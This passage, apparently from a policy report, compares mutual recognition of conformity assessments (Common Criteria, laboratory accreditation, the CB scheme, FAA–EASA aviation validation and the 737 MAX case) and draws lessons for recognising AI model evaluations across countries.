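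### When the vendor pays the laboratory

Oversight of each certificate matters because the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Anderson and Fuloria argue that this produces a race to the bottom, because a laboratory that finds too many faults may lose its customer to a more lenient one. The designers of the Common Criteria expected governments to prevent this by licensing laboratories and disciplining bad ones. But Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, however many vulnerabilities were later found in products it had evaluated.

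Critics suggest that governments avoid disciplining the laboratories they license because it would damage confidence in their own schemes. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel, were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government could then either drop its objection or challenge a laboratory it had licensed, and it dropped the objection. This is one case, as told by critics, but the same conflict of interest would exist in any country that both licenses laboratories and wants foreigners to trust them.

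Another of their examples supports government oversight more than it counts against it. British banks described the terminals where shoppers enter their PINs as "Common Criteria Evaluated". Under the relevant profile, tampering with one should have cost an attacker at least $25,000, yet researchers found the two most common models trivial to hack. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that regulated the laboratories, said it had never certified the terminals. A laboratory had evaluated them privately for the banks, which kept the report and the laboratory's name secret. The failure was therefore in an evaluation that the government had not reviewed, although GCHQ can be blamed for letting the banks use the Common Criteria name.

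Defenders of the system rely on that review. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* describes the American scheme, for instance, in which a government validation body gives laboratories technical guidance and checks their results against the standard. A lenient laboratory would have to get its report past an official who has no financial stake in the sale. This is a real safeguard, and the appliance schemes in which manufacturers declare their own conformity have no equivalent.

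This safeguard is limited because the official mostly sees what the laboratory chose to write down, and a thorough report may describe a shallow search for vulnerabilities. Mutual recognition also lets a vendor choose among countries as well as laboratories, since every issuing member's certificate counts equally abroad. Governments that want to keep their laboratories in business could then face some of the same pressure as the laboratories. In 2013, atsec complained that the CCRA neither specified the technical competence that schemes and laboratories needed nor had proper procedures for overseeing them. The company sells evaluations and would gain from stricter treatment of cheaper rivals, but the cut to EAL2 suggests that some governments had similar worries.

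EUCC relies more on the safeguard because it allows laboratories and certifiers to belong to the same corporate group. atsec's *Our first EUCC certificate* announces a "substantial" certificate for Blancco File Eraser, a program that deletes data securely. atsec's certification body issued the certificate after atsec's Swedish laboratory evaluated the product. Accreditation rules require certifiers to manage such conflicts of interest, and there is no sign that anything went wrong here. But if nobody from a government reviews such an evaluation, the group can point only to accreditation if it is accused of leniency.

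### Flaws in certified products

Serious flaws do turn up in certified products, as we would expect if evaluations were badly lenient. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec et al., 2017) showed that a software library from the German chipmaker Infineon generated weak cryptographic keys, which let an attacker work out the secret half of a key from the public half. The library was in identity cards, passports and other devices, including some with certificates above EAL5.

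*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reports another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library. An attacker with physical access to a chip could recover a secret key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic signals during a calculation. The flaw went undetected for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Those evaluations covered related products and followed similar methods, so they were not independent searches. As in the earlier calculation for AI tests, repeating a test adds little when the testers all miss the same flaws.

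Major failures cannot show how well certification usually works, because researchers rarely publish papers about flaws that evaluators caught before a product went on sale. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar, Svenda and colleagues, 2024) used software to extract data from tens of thousands of certification documents and matched the certified products with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. Some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, which suggests that parts of the process may be useful. The correlation could have other causes, though. Careful developers may choose stricter evaluations, and researchers attack popular products more often than obscure ones. Measuring the effect of certification itself would require comparing certified products with similar uncertified ones.

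Some of the flaws are also weak evidence of whether the laboratory was honest. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) explains that a certificate covers a particular version and configuration and does not establish that the product is secure today. The CCRA moves certificates to an archive after five years unless the issuer extends them, but an attacker may discover a new technique the day after the evaluation ends.

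### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

Better evidence on the effect of payment comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large factories there had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a package of changes:

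- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so their errors under the old rules were not simply due to a lack of skill.

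The experiment shows that dependence on a client can corrupt an audit almost completely, and that a regulator can correct much of this. It doesn't show which change had the largest effect, because the factories received them all together. The results also apply imperfectly to computer security. A second engineer can check a reading by measuring the same chimney, but checking a search for vulnerabilities requires another expert search, and even an honest first evaluator may have missed what the second one finds. Certification bodies in the CCRA also review every evaluation, which probably catches some of the leniency that went unchecked in Gujarat.

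For AI, the lesson applies most directly to the independent evaluators that developers engage under the EU's Code of Practice. The British AI institute does not depend on fees from the companies whose models it tests, although it needs their goodwill for access. A government could assign private evaluators at random and pay them from a common fund. But if it gave equal weight to certificates from countries that still let developers choose, a developer who wanted a lenient evaluator could go there instead. To prevent this, the members of a recognition arrangement would have to adopt the reform together or refuse certificates from countries that had not.

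## How does laboratory accreditation make a test report acceptable elsewhere?

A regulator who receives a foreign test report usually knows little about the laboratory that wrote it. So an accreditation body checks the laboratory, accreditation bodies from other countries check that body, and all of them agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. This system is much larger than the Common Criteria arrangement and covers almost anything a laboratory can measure, including drinking water and blood samples. In 2024 it included more than 114,600 laboratories, according to *Facts & Figures* from the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which ran the system until the end of 2025.

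### From the laboratory to its accreditor's peers

Suppose the Korean laboratory that tests coffee machines wants other countries to rely on its reports. It applies to an accreditation body in South Korea, which sends assessors to check the laboratory's work against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The assessors look at staff training, instrument calibration, the choice of methods and the laboratory's impartiality, and they watch technicians carry out tests. If the laboratory meets the standard, the body accredits it for a stated list of tests, called its scope.

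Some laboratories have a flexible scope, which lets them change a method without applying again, as long as the change stays within the competence the accreditation body has confirmed. Accredited AI evaluators would probably need something similar, because their methods change quickly.

Accreditation bodies must also meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Its second edition, *Conformity assessment* (2017), requires them to operate competently, consistently and impartially. They must be independent of the laboratories and the laboratories' clients. They normally don't distribute profits, and their authority generally comes from government.

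Accreditation involves less supervision than the Common Criteria, because nobody outside the laboratory has to review each report. The accreditation body reassesses the laboratory periodically and trusts it to work the same way in between.

Other accreditation bodies then check the accreditation body through peer evaluation. Regional groups such as the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) and the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC) organise most of these evaluations. The regional groups are also assessed every four years, according to EA's *Global ACI Recognition*.

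### What the peers look at

ILAC and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), its counterpart for certifiers, wrote the current rules for peer assessment. Under these rules (IAF/ILAC, 2025), the visiting team receives the accreditation body's documents three months ahead and preferably spends a full week on the assessment. The team reads a sample of files for every standard the body uses and checks, among other things, whether the assessors sent to each laboratory had the right expertise.

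The team also accompanies the body's assessors to watch them assess laboratories, which is called witnessing. Normally the team witnesses at least one assessment for each standard. If a risk analysis supports it, the team can skip up to half of the standards, but those must be covered the next time the body is assessed.

Several rules are meant to keep assessors from becoming too friendly with the accreditation body they assess. Most members of a reassessment team must be new to the body, and the same person should not lead two full assessments of it in a row. A separate group, with no one from the team or the body, makes the decision. It can approve the body for the usual four years or a shorter period, wait for proof that the body has corrected its faults, or suspend or expel it.

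APAC sent five people from the United States, Thailand, India and Malaysia to reassess New Zealand's accreditation body over six days, according to IANZ's *APAC Evaluation Update*. In Europe, EA (2026) scheduled 21 peer assessments for the year and completed 12 by the end of June. Most were routine reassessments or extensions to new activities, but the Montenegrin body had an "extraordinary" assessment.

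ILAC's 121 member bodies had an average of about 950 accredited laboratories each, and on these visits a team might see only a handful of them. The team has to infer from a few assessments and a sample of files that the body is also careful with the others. The assessors also know that colleagues from other bodies will one day assess them, which gives them some reason to be lenient. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are, because the full reports are generally confidential.

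### The arrangement and its new owner

In 2000, 36 accreditation bodies from 28 economies signed the ILAC arrangement, which made these checks the basis for mutual recognition. It took effect on 31 January 2001, according to OECD's *ILAC Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*. It first covered testing and calibration laboratories, and ILAC later added inspection bodies, organisers of proficiency tests and producers of reference materials. By 15 October 2025, it had 121 signatories representing 122 economies (ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat*).

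The arrangement, ILAC (2022), requires each signatory to treat another signatory's accreditation of a laboratory as equivalent to its own. The signatory must accept that laboratory's endorsed reports "for its own purposes", on the same basis as reports from laboratories it accredited itself, and must encourage others in its economy to accept them. Signatories therefore recognise the laboratory's competence, but make no commitment about what any product must achieve.

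An accreditation body gains recognition for each activity separately. Lithuania's, for example, has had recognition for testing since January 2018 but for product certification only since July 2019, according to Global ACI's *Signature Sheet, Global-ACI Mutual Recognition Arrangement* (2026).

On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced ILAC and IAF and merged their arrangements into one. It started with 126 accreditation bodies as full members. Existing accreditations remained valid, and most former ILAC and IAF members had transferred by 14 April, according to Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026).

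Germany was a holdout. In February 2025 a board that advises the German government recommended against joining the new organisation. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, gives its account of the reasons in *German Accreditation Advisory Board*. One was that laboratories and certifiers could become voting members and so influence the rules for their own supervisors. This resembles the worry that Common Criteria laboratories could choose a lenient supervisor, except that here the supervised bodies would gain votes.

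European accreditation bodies negotiated changes to the statutes, and on 27 December 2025 DAkkS declared its intention to join (DAkkS's *Possible agreement between GLOBAC and 41 WTO Member States*), but it attended the April 2026 meeting only as an observer. The members were due to vote on the changes in June, and the German economics ministry would make the final decision on joining, according to DAkkS (2026).

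The takeover also created a practical problem, because laws and contracts around the world refer to ILAC by name and laboratories print its mark on their reports. Global ACI expected the old marks to remain in use until at least 1 January 2029. NATA's *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Global ACI had paused the introduction of its own mark until it could register the trademark in its members' economies.

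### Why two readings can be compared

Recognition would be of little use if competent laboratories got different results when testing the same coffee machine. ISO/IEC 17025 therefore sets requirements for the measurements as well as for the people who make them.

A laboratory must use methods that suit their purpose. If it uses a published standard method, it has to verify that it can carry out that method properly. If it invents or changes a method, it has to validate the method, for example by measuring samples whose true values it knows and by checking that a small change in temperature or a different operator does not alter the result much.

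The laboratory's measurements must also be traceable, meaning that an unbroken chain of calibrations connects them to a recognised reference. For example, a specialist laboratory might calibrate the leakage meter using an instrument that was checked at a national measurement institute, which maintains a standard for the ampere. A laboratory in Australia can follow a different chain to the same unit. *Global ACI*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), describes how the bureau works with the accreditation bodies to maintain these links.

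Every calibration in the chain adds uncertainty, as do the instrument, the room and the operator, and a laboratory has to estimate the total. If it reports a leakage current of 0.49 ± 0.03 milliamperes, the true value is probably between 0.46 and 0.52. If the limit is 0.5, the machine's true leakage could be above or below it, whereas a result of 0.49 ± 0.005 would be a clear pass.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that declares a pass or fail to apply a stated rule for handling measurement uncertainty. Another country may prefer a stricter rule, but it can apply that rule to the same measurement only if the report includes the uncertainty.

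### Sending the same item to every laboratory

Proficiency testing checks whether accreditation works. An organiser sends the same item, or samples from one batch, to many laboratories, which measure it without knowing the reference value. The organiser then compares their results. ILAC's members had accredited more than 810 organisers of these tests by 2024.

A common way to score the answers is the z-score:

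z = (x_lab − x_ref) / σ

Here x_lab is the laboratory's result, x_ref is the reference value, and σ is the standard deviation the organiser sets for the test, based on how much spread is acceptable among competent laboratories. By the usual convention, a score with an absolute value of 2 or less is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 is a warning, and one of 3 or more is unsatisfactory.

The z-score ignores how accurate each laboratory claimed to be. The E_n number takes that into account:

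E_n = (x_lab − x_ref) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

U_lab is the laboratory's stated uncertainty for its result, and U_ref is the uncertainty of the reference value. Both are "expanded" uncertainties, wide enough that the interval around each value should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The result is satisfactory if E_n lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the gap between the laboratory's result and the reference value is too big for their stated uncertainties to explain.

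Suppose a national measurement institute builds a sealed box that leaks a steady current of 0.400 mA, with an uncertainty of 0.003 mA. An organiser sends the box to three laboratories in turn and sets σ at 0.010 mA.

| | Result (mA) | Stated uncertainty (mA) | z | E_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 0.403 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Laboratory B | 0.412 | 0.010 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| Laboratory C | 0.424 | 0.030 | 2.4 | 0.80 |

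For Laboratory B, the difference from the reference is 0.012 mA and the combined uncertainty is √(0.010² + 0.003²) = 0.0104 mA, so E_n is 0.012 / 0.0104 = 1.15. Laboratory B fails on E_n, even though its result is closer to the reference than Laboratory C's, because it claimed more accuracy than it achieved. Laboratory C passes on E_n because it stated a large uncertainty, but its z-score brings a warning because the organiser expected a more accurate result.

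The two scores therefore catch different faults. A laboratory could pass every E_n test by stating a very large uncertainty, but the z-score discourages this. Both faults should worry a foreign regulator, because a reading from Laboratory C may be too uncertain to use near a limit, and one from Laboratory B may make an unsafe product look safe.

Proficiency tests have limits too. Laboratories usually know which item is the test, so a good score may reflect more care than they give ordinary customers' items. Each round also covers only a few of the measurements in a laboratory's scope.

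The reference value can be a more serious problem. The institute that built the box knows the current independently of the three laboratories. Where no such source exists, organisers often derive the reference from the participants' own results, so an error that most of them share becomes part of the reference and doesn't show up in the scores. AI institutes that run joint tests face the same problem, because nobody can supply an independent figure for how dangerous a model is. They can check whether their results agree, but the results would also agree if every institute overlooked the same dangerous ability.

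### One report and a list of national differences

Under the CB scheme, test reports for electrical goods can be used in countries with different rules. An association of European test bodies started it, and the International Electrotechnical Commission took it over in 1985. The scheme's peer assessments are separate from ILAC's but also rely on ISO/IEC 17025, according to a comparison of the commission's schemes by IECEx, which covers equipment for explosive atmospheres.

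The scheme starts from a common international standard for each type of product. A country that keeps different requirements must declare them in detail to the IECEE secretariat, which publishes them. Manufacturers and laboratories can then look up each country's requirements before they begin testing.

Suppose the international standard allows the Korean coffee machine to leak up to 0.5 mA of current. Country A has adopted the standard unchanged. Country B has declared that it also requires a test at its own mains voltage, and Country C has declared a lower leakage limit of 0.25 mA. The manufacturer asks the Korean laboratory to test for all three countries' requirements.

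The laboratory runs the common tests once and adds the test at Country B's voltage. It measures a leakage of 0.4 mA at the standard voltage, and we assume the machine also passes at Country B's. The report then supports approval in Countries A and B. It also shows that the machine fails in Country C, so the manufacturer can redesign it or give up on that market before shipping anything there.

The CB certificate can list the national differences that the laboratory covered. The manufacturer submits the certificate and the report to apply for the national marks of Countries A and B. If the manufacturer later wants to sell in Country D, which has declared a difference that the report doesn't cover, the certifier there may require only the missing test.

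The scheme is also meant to save time. According to NEMA, its rules require certifiers to arrange testing within a month of an application and encourage them to prioritize products that already have a CB certificate. Manufacturers evidently found this useful, as the number of certificates issued annually rose from 15,893 in 1999 to 24,259 in 2001.

The published list leaves each country's rules in place but separates the tests every country requires from those only one country requires, so laboratories repeat fewer tests. The certificate covers only the sample that the laboratory tested. BSI describes the scheme as a simple "type test" with no ongoing requirements, so a national authority that wants factory inspections has to arrange them separately.

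### What accreditation leaves open

An accredited laboratory can carry out a test accurately even if the test misses an important hazard. Suppose the coffee machine connects to the internet, and a hacker can switch on its heater while the tank is empty. A laboratory with a faultless calibration chain and excellent proficiency scores may measure the leakage current perfectly, but that measurement won't reveal the vulnerability. The committees that write product standards, and the governments that adopt them, have to decide which hazards need a test.

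Validating a method does little to show whether it tests for the right danger. It can show that a meter and a procedure measure leakage current accurately enough, but not that leakage is the main danger. Electrical safety committees know what to look for because of a long history of shocks and fires. AI evaluators have much less experience of actual harm. An accreditation body could confirm that an evaluator ran a set of chemistry questions correctly without knowing whether the score predicts that the model would help somebody make a weapon.

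Accreditation also doesn't oblige a regulator to accept a report. ILAC's aim was "accredited once, accepted everywhere", but under clause 10, its arrangement creates no binding obligations in domestic or international law. The signatories were accreditation bodies, which could promise to accept reports themselves but not that their governments would. According to DAkkS, recognition under Global ACI's arrangement likewise follows only if a law refers to the arrangement or the parties to a private scheme agree to it by contract.

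Within the EU, a regulation requires national authorities to accept accreditations granted by other member states' accreditation bodies. According to DAkkS, the European Commission wrote in January 2025 that this duty does not cover agreements made under the new global organisation, and that extending it would take a separate EU law or a trade agreement.

The EU's carbon border charge, which applies to the emissions from making certain imported goods such as steel and cement, has a similar restriction. An independent verifier must check the emissions, and only an accreditation body from the EU or the wider European Economic Area can accredit the verifier for this purpose. A Korean verifier therefore has to apply to a European body, even if the global arrangement covers its accreditation at home. EU lawmakers evidently wanted bodies that answer to EU law to supervise the verifiers.

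Other governments can write the global arrangement into their rules. Global ACI offers a model clause, which requires results to come from bodies accredited by one of its signatories "for the relevant standard and scope". A regulator that adopts the clause no longer has to investigate each foreign laboratory, but must let the arrangement's members decide which accreditation bodies are good enough.

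## How do aviation authorities accept each other's certificates?

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, a government authority has to approve the design. An American manufacturer that wants to sell an airliner in the United States and the European Union needs approval from both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Since 1 May 2011, an agreement between the US and the EU has let each agency rely on much of the other's work.

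The aviation agreement binds both sides, whereas the global accreditation arrangement leaves governments free to refuse a foreign test report. Article 4 of the FAA's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community* requires each side to accept the other's findings and approvals on terms set out in annexes. Unless an annex provides otherwise, neither side has to recognise the other's standards. An American airliner therefore still has to meet European rules, even if American officials do most of the checking.

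### One agency certifies and the other validates

The FAA certifies designs from companies in the United States, and EASA certifies designs from companies in the EU. The other agency then validates the design, which means that it approves what the first has certified or is about to certify. (Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein belong to EASA but not to the EU, so the agreement does not apply to them, according to EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*.)

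The aircraft design annex in the FAA's *Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* covers a new design only if the manufacturer applied first to the agency on its own side of the Atlantic. An American manufacturer therefore has to start with the FAA and cannot look for a lenient country, as Common Criteria vendors can.

The rules that a design must meet are its "certification basis", and an airliner for both the American and European markets has two. The FAA checks an American airliner against the American rules and, for most of the design, against the European ones on EASA's behalf. If the agencies interpret a rule differently, the agency whose rule it is decides. The FAA's role is like that of the Korean laboratory that tests a coffee machine against another country's leakage limit, except that the FAA is also a regulator.

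### Three routes to approval

The FAA and EASA set out their working rules in *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. The rules provide three routes for accepting a certificate, each requiring more work from the accepting agency than the one before.

| Route | Typical cases | What the validating agency does | Limit on its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, most repairs, non-critical parts | Nothing; it receives no application and issues no certificate | No hours and no fee |
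| Streamlined validation | A conventional new propeller or piston engine; a routine change that requires a new certificate | Checks that the paperwork is complete and issues its own certificate | 8 working hours within 20 working days for a new type; 4 hours within 15 days for a change |
| Technical validation | A new airliner; a major change that uses new technology | Examines selected subjects and issues its own certificate | A quarter of the actions that a full certification would take |

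The current procedures are Revision 7, which took effect on 18 November 2023, with an amendment effective 10 June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. The most important change came with Revision 6, in force from March 2018, which gave all design changes a common set of routes, as EASA's *FAQ n.44038* explains. Revision 7 keeps these routes and requires each agency to record how many projects it validates, how long they take and how many hours it spends on technical validations. These figures are meant to show whether the agencies are meeting the goals of a roadmap they adopted in February 2023.

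The 2025 amendment mainly reduced paperwork. The FAA and EASA had found that they required more documents for exported parts than for parts used at home. The amendment also gives EASA a simpler way to approve an American modification on a single used light aircraft being imported, if the modification's designer won't apply for European approval.

### What sends a design for closer examination

The certifying agency sorts the applications. New airliners, helicopters and jet engines always go to technical validation. A major change to an existing design goes there if it meets any one of ten criteria, for example if:

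- it uses technology that is new to the validating agency, or uses familiar technology in a way that casts doubt on the usual assumptions about it
- the manufacturer wants to show compliance by a new method
- either agency has to grant an exemption or write a "special condition", a rule for a feature that the existing rules don't adequately cover
- it affects noise or emissions in certain ways
- it involves a subject on the validating agency's list of "safety emphasis items".

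Technology counts as new only if it is new to the agency as a whole. This prevents some unnecessary reviews, because an engineer who has never seen a technology can't insist on examining it if colleagues have already dealt with it.

Each agency publishes its emphasis items for each class of aircraft. The FAA wants to check how European airliners cope with icing from large supercooled drops, which stay liquid below freezing until they hit the aircraft. For American light aeroplanes, EASA's *EU/US BASA Safety Emphasis Items (SEI) List for CS 23* (2024) included large lithium batteries, hybrid propulsion and speech recognition, which might struggle with European languages and accents.

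The agencies identify "significant standards differences", where a design that meets one side's minimum could fall short of the other's, and they expect to trust each other to check most of these. A difference becomes an emphasis item only if one of the agencies has little experience of applying the rule, the rule matters to the whole aircraft or a critical feature, and deciding whether a design complies takes engineering judgement. The aviation agencies continue to recognise each other's certificates but examine the difficult judgements themselves, whereas members of the Common Criteria arrangement responded to their doubts about foreign judgement by recognising fewer certificates.

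The validating agency can also come to trust its counterpart one subject at a time. Once it is confident that the other agency understands a special method of showing compliance, it can move that item to a second part of the list, where it no longer triggers a technical validation.

A new frontier model would probably meet the criteria for closer examination almost every time, because its abilities are partly new and evaluators keep changing their methods. A similar arrangement for AI might save little testing at first, but it would save more as the institutes agreed on how to run particular tests.

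### A new airliner

Suppose an American company designs an airliner whose flight-control computers use multicore processors. It wants to sell the aircraft in both the United States and Europe from the start, so it asks for European validation while the FAA is still certifying the design. The agencies have to do some coordination, but the company can deal with European requirements before it finishes the aircraft. If it waited for the American certificate, it might have to change a completed design.

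The FAA sends EASA an application describing the aircraft, its unusual features, the rules that should apply and the proposed ways of showing compliance. EASA has ten working days to acknowledge the application and 30 to ask for anything missing. It then writes a work plan listing the subjects it will examine. The plan would probably include the processors, since EASA (2025) added multicore processors to its emphasis items for airliners in December. If the seats and cargo doors are conventional, EASA leaves them to the FAA.

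EASA's engineers next meet the manufacturer, normally with the FAA present, to learn how the aircraft works and how the company plans to show that it complies. They may also fly the aircraft to get to know it and find late problems, but the procedures forbid using these flights to repeat the FAA's checks.

EASA needs a specific reason to go further and read a test report on the processors. The usual reasons are that the issue is new to the agency and requires judgement, or that a similar design has been involved in an accident or incident. EASA's managers have to approve the review. If the work plan goes beyond the published criteria, the FAA is supposed to challenge it, and the dispute can go up through both agencies' management.

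When EASA finishes its review, it tells the FAA that it is ready for a statement of compliance. The FAA completes its own certification and declares that the aircraft meets the European certification basis, including the many rules that EASA never checked. EASA then issues a European type certificate.

Under the annex, this should take EASA no more than 25% of the actions it would need to fully certify a comparable European airliner. The negotiators evidently did not assume that new procedures alone would reduce the work, because the fee is to fall to 25% only after a joint board confirms that both agencies have reduced their involvement as planned. Until then, the validating agency charges 95% of the full fee.

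### A replacement part

Now suppose a small American supplier makes a replacement latch for the tray tables in the same airliner. It did not design the original latch and has no licence from the company that did. It submits test results and calculations to the FAA, which grants it a parts manufacturer approval, a combined permission to make and sell the latch.

EASA accepts the American approval of the latch automatically because the latch is not a "critical component", a term that typically covers parts with a mandatory replacement time or inspection interval. The supplier pays no European fee, and a European airline can buy the latch once the airliner has its European certificate. The latch ships with an FAA release form, on which the supplier should note that the part is not critical. Since the 2025 amendment, American repair stations with EASA approval can often fit such parts without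 the form, if other documents trace them to an approved manufacturer and show that they match the approved design.

If the supplier made a turbine disc instead, a mistake would be much more serious, because an engine disc has a limited life and can destroy the aircraft if it breaks up in flight. Without a licence from the engine's designer, the supplier would need a separate European approval for the disc, and EASA would put its application through technical validation. EASA would rely on the American approval alone for the latch but not for the disc, even if the same officials had approved both.

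EASA concedes more for most repairs. When the FAA approves the design of a repair to an American aircraft, EASA accepts it without any finding that the repair meets the European certification basis. The FAA does the same for European repairs. The airliner itself had to satisfy both sets of rules, but for these repairs the agencies come close to treating each other's rules as equivalent. Few trade agreements do that for whole products.

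### Moving light aircraft to an easier route

The agencies have begun to apply the same reasoning to whole aircraft. *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft* (Daeschler, 2024) sets out a lighter process for conventional gliders, light aeroplanes, small helicopters and balloons. Daeschler, EASA's certification director, pointed out that both agencies needed their limited resources for innovative and riskier projects.

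For these aircraft, the validating agency now reviews the flight manual, the maintenance instructions, and the noise and emissions data. It ignores its own list of emphasis items, though it still deals with any new special conditions or methods. Electric and hybrid aircraft still go through the normal process because their designs are unconventional.

A revised annex of February 2026 describes this as an intermediate step. The agencies plan to record the problems they find in each other's manuals and to train staff in each other's requirements. If two years of experience resolve their concerns, they will stop reviewing every manual. They eventually want to accept low-risk aircraft automatically, but they would first have to revise the agreement, especially on noise and emissions. In June 2026 they also promised to align their approval of advanced technologies, with regular reviews by their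 leaders, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026).

### How the agencies check each other

A Bilateral Oversight Board runs the agreement. The FAA and the European Commission chair it jointly, each side has one vote, and every decision needs both votes. Below it, a Certification Oversight Board led by the FAA and EASA approves the procedures, reviews the figures on validation work each year, and settles technical disputes that lower officials could not resolve.

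The agencies also audit each other's approvals. Each year, the certifying agency provides a list of the approvals that its counterpart accepted without review, and the counterpart picks some and examines the files. The counterpart can also check whether the certifying agency was right to use the streamlined route for an application. If it disagrees while the application is open, it must continue on that route and raise the matter later.

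Auditors cannot normally reopen a certificate. Unless they find an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules, they can use the audit results only for purposes such as improving the procedures, the emphasis lists and staff training. This protects manufacturers from having to get the same approval twice. It also means an agency may find poor work and still have to leave the approval in place.

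These audits are mostly document reviews, though the procedures allow visits and let each agency observe the other's internal audits. Like reviews of Common Criteria reports, they can miss careless work that is neatly documented. Technical validation is a better check because a second team studies the actual design. The agencies do this with every new airliner, so they see more of each other's work than accreditation bodies that visit one another every four years.

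### When a fault appears in service

The certifying agency remains responsible for a design throughout its life. It tracks failures and accidents and investigates suspected dangers. If it finds an unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct the problem. If the manufacturer gives up its certificate, the agency must continue this work until a new owner takes over or the agency revokes the certificate.

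Suppose airlines in Spain report that the flight-control computers on the American airliner sometimes restart in flight. The Spanish authority tells the FAA, which investigates and issues a directive ordering a software fix. The FAA sends EASA the directive, the number of aircraft in service worldwide, and an estimate of the labour and parts needed. EASA normally orders the same fix in its own directive. In an emergency, the FAA has to warn EASA before publishing the directive.

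If the agencies disagree about whether the fault is dangerous, EASA should consult the FAA, which has to explain in writing why it objects to a directive. EASA can go ahead anyway, as it did when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX a day before the FAA did. Any later application for a major change that affects a directive EASA issued alone has to go through technical validation.

Common Criteria certificates come with much less support of this kind, and a foreign buyer relies mainly on the vendor to fix flaws. An AI institute that shared a test result might not promise to watch for problems after release either. To match the aviation system, a government would have to negotiate for continuing reports and a duty to investigate as well as the test result.

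### Whom the agencies trust, and how they can stop

The agreement rests on trust between regulators, but some of the people who make the findings work for industry. The FAA delegates checks to private individuals and to staff inside manufacturers, and EASA relies on approved design organisations. Article 4 requires each side to give findings from the other's delegates the same weight as findings from the agency itself. Delegation systems created after the agreement took effect must first go through "confidence building". A validating agency may therefore be relying on an employee of the company whose aircraft it is approving, with the other regulator's supervision as the main safeguard.

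Under Article 15, each side may still choose its own level of safety and change its rules, even if the other objects. It may also act immediately against a danger, as long as it informs the other side within 15 days. The validating agency can ask for design data at any time, even after approving the aircraft.

The agreement is binding, but no court enforces it. If the agencies cannot settle a dispute over an approval, they take it to the Bilateral Oversight Board, where either side can block a decision. If that fails too, either side can stop accepting the disputed type of finding 30 days after giving written notice. Either can also end the whole agreement with 60 days' notice. Certificates already granted would remain valid in both cases, so airlines would not have to ground their fleets.

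## Why have some recognition agreements stalled or lost trust?

On 12 March 2019 EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that it and the FAA had both approved two years earlier. The aviation agreement between the EU and the US survived, but EASA's trust in the FAA took years to recover. Some other agreements stalled because regulators never gained enough confidence in their foreign counterparts to begin recognition, and governments have sometimes withheld recognition in disputes that had little to do with safety.

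### The 737 MAX crashes

The 737 MAX was the fourth generation of an airliner that first flew in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which kept the aircraft's handling within the rules in conditions such as the approach to a stall. MCAS could push the nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.

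On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both accidents, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor showed 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3. Many pilots had not known that MCAS existed, EASA noted when it proposed conditions for letting the aircraft fly again.

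The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concludes that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks on it were adequate. MCAS had become much more aggressive during development, but Boeing had not consistently updated the safety assessments. The draft flight crew manual also no longer described MCAS, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of it either.

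The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing staff acting on the FAA's behalf. The panel concluded that a lack of resources may have left too few FAA specialists on the project, though it did not object to delegation itself. Some FAA engineers had limited experience with key technical aspects of the aircraft. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who did the checking.

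### What EASA had examined

EASA did some of its own checks before it approved the aircraft. As it does in validations today, it concentrated mainly on new features, such as the engines, the electronically controlled wing spoilers and the cockpit displays. But nobody had adequately pointed out to EASA that MCAS was new or critical, and after the crashes its engineers had to study the system from first principles.

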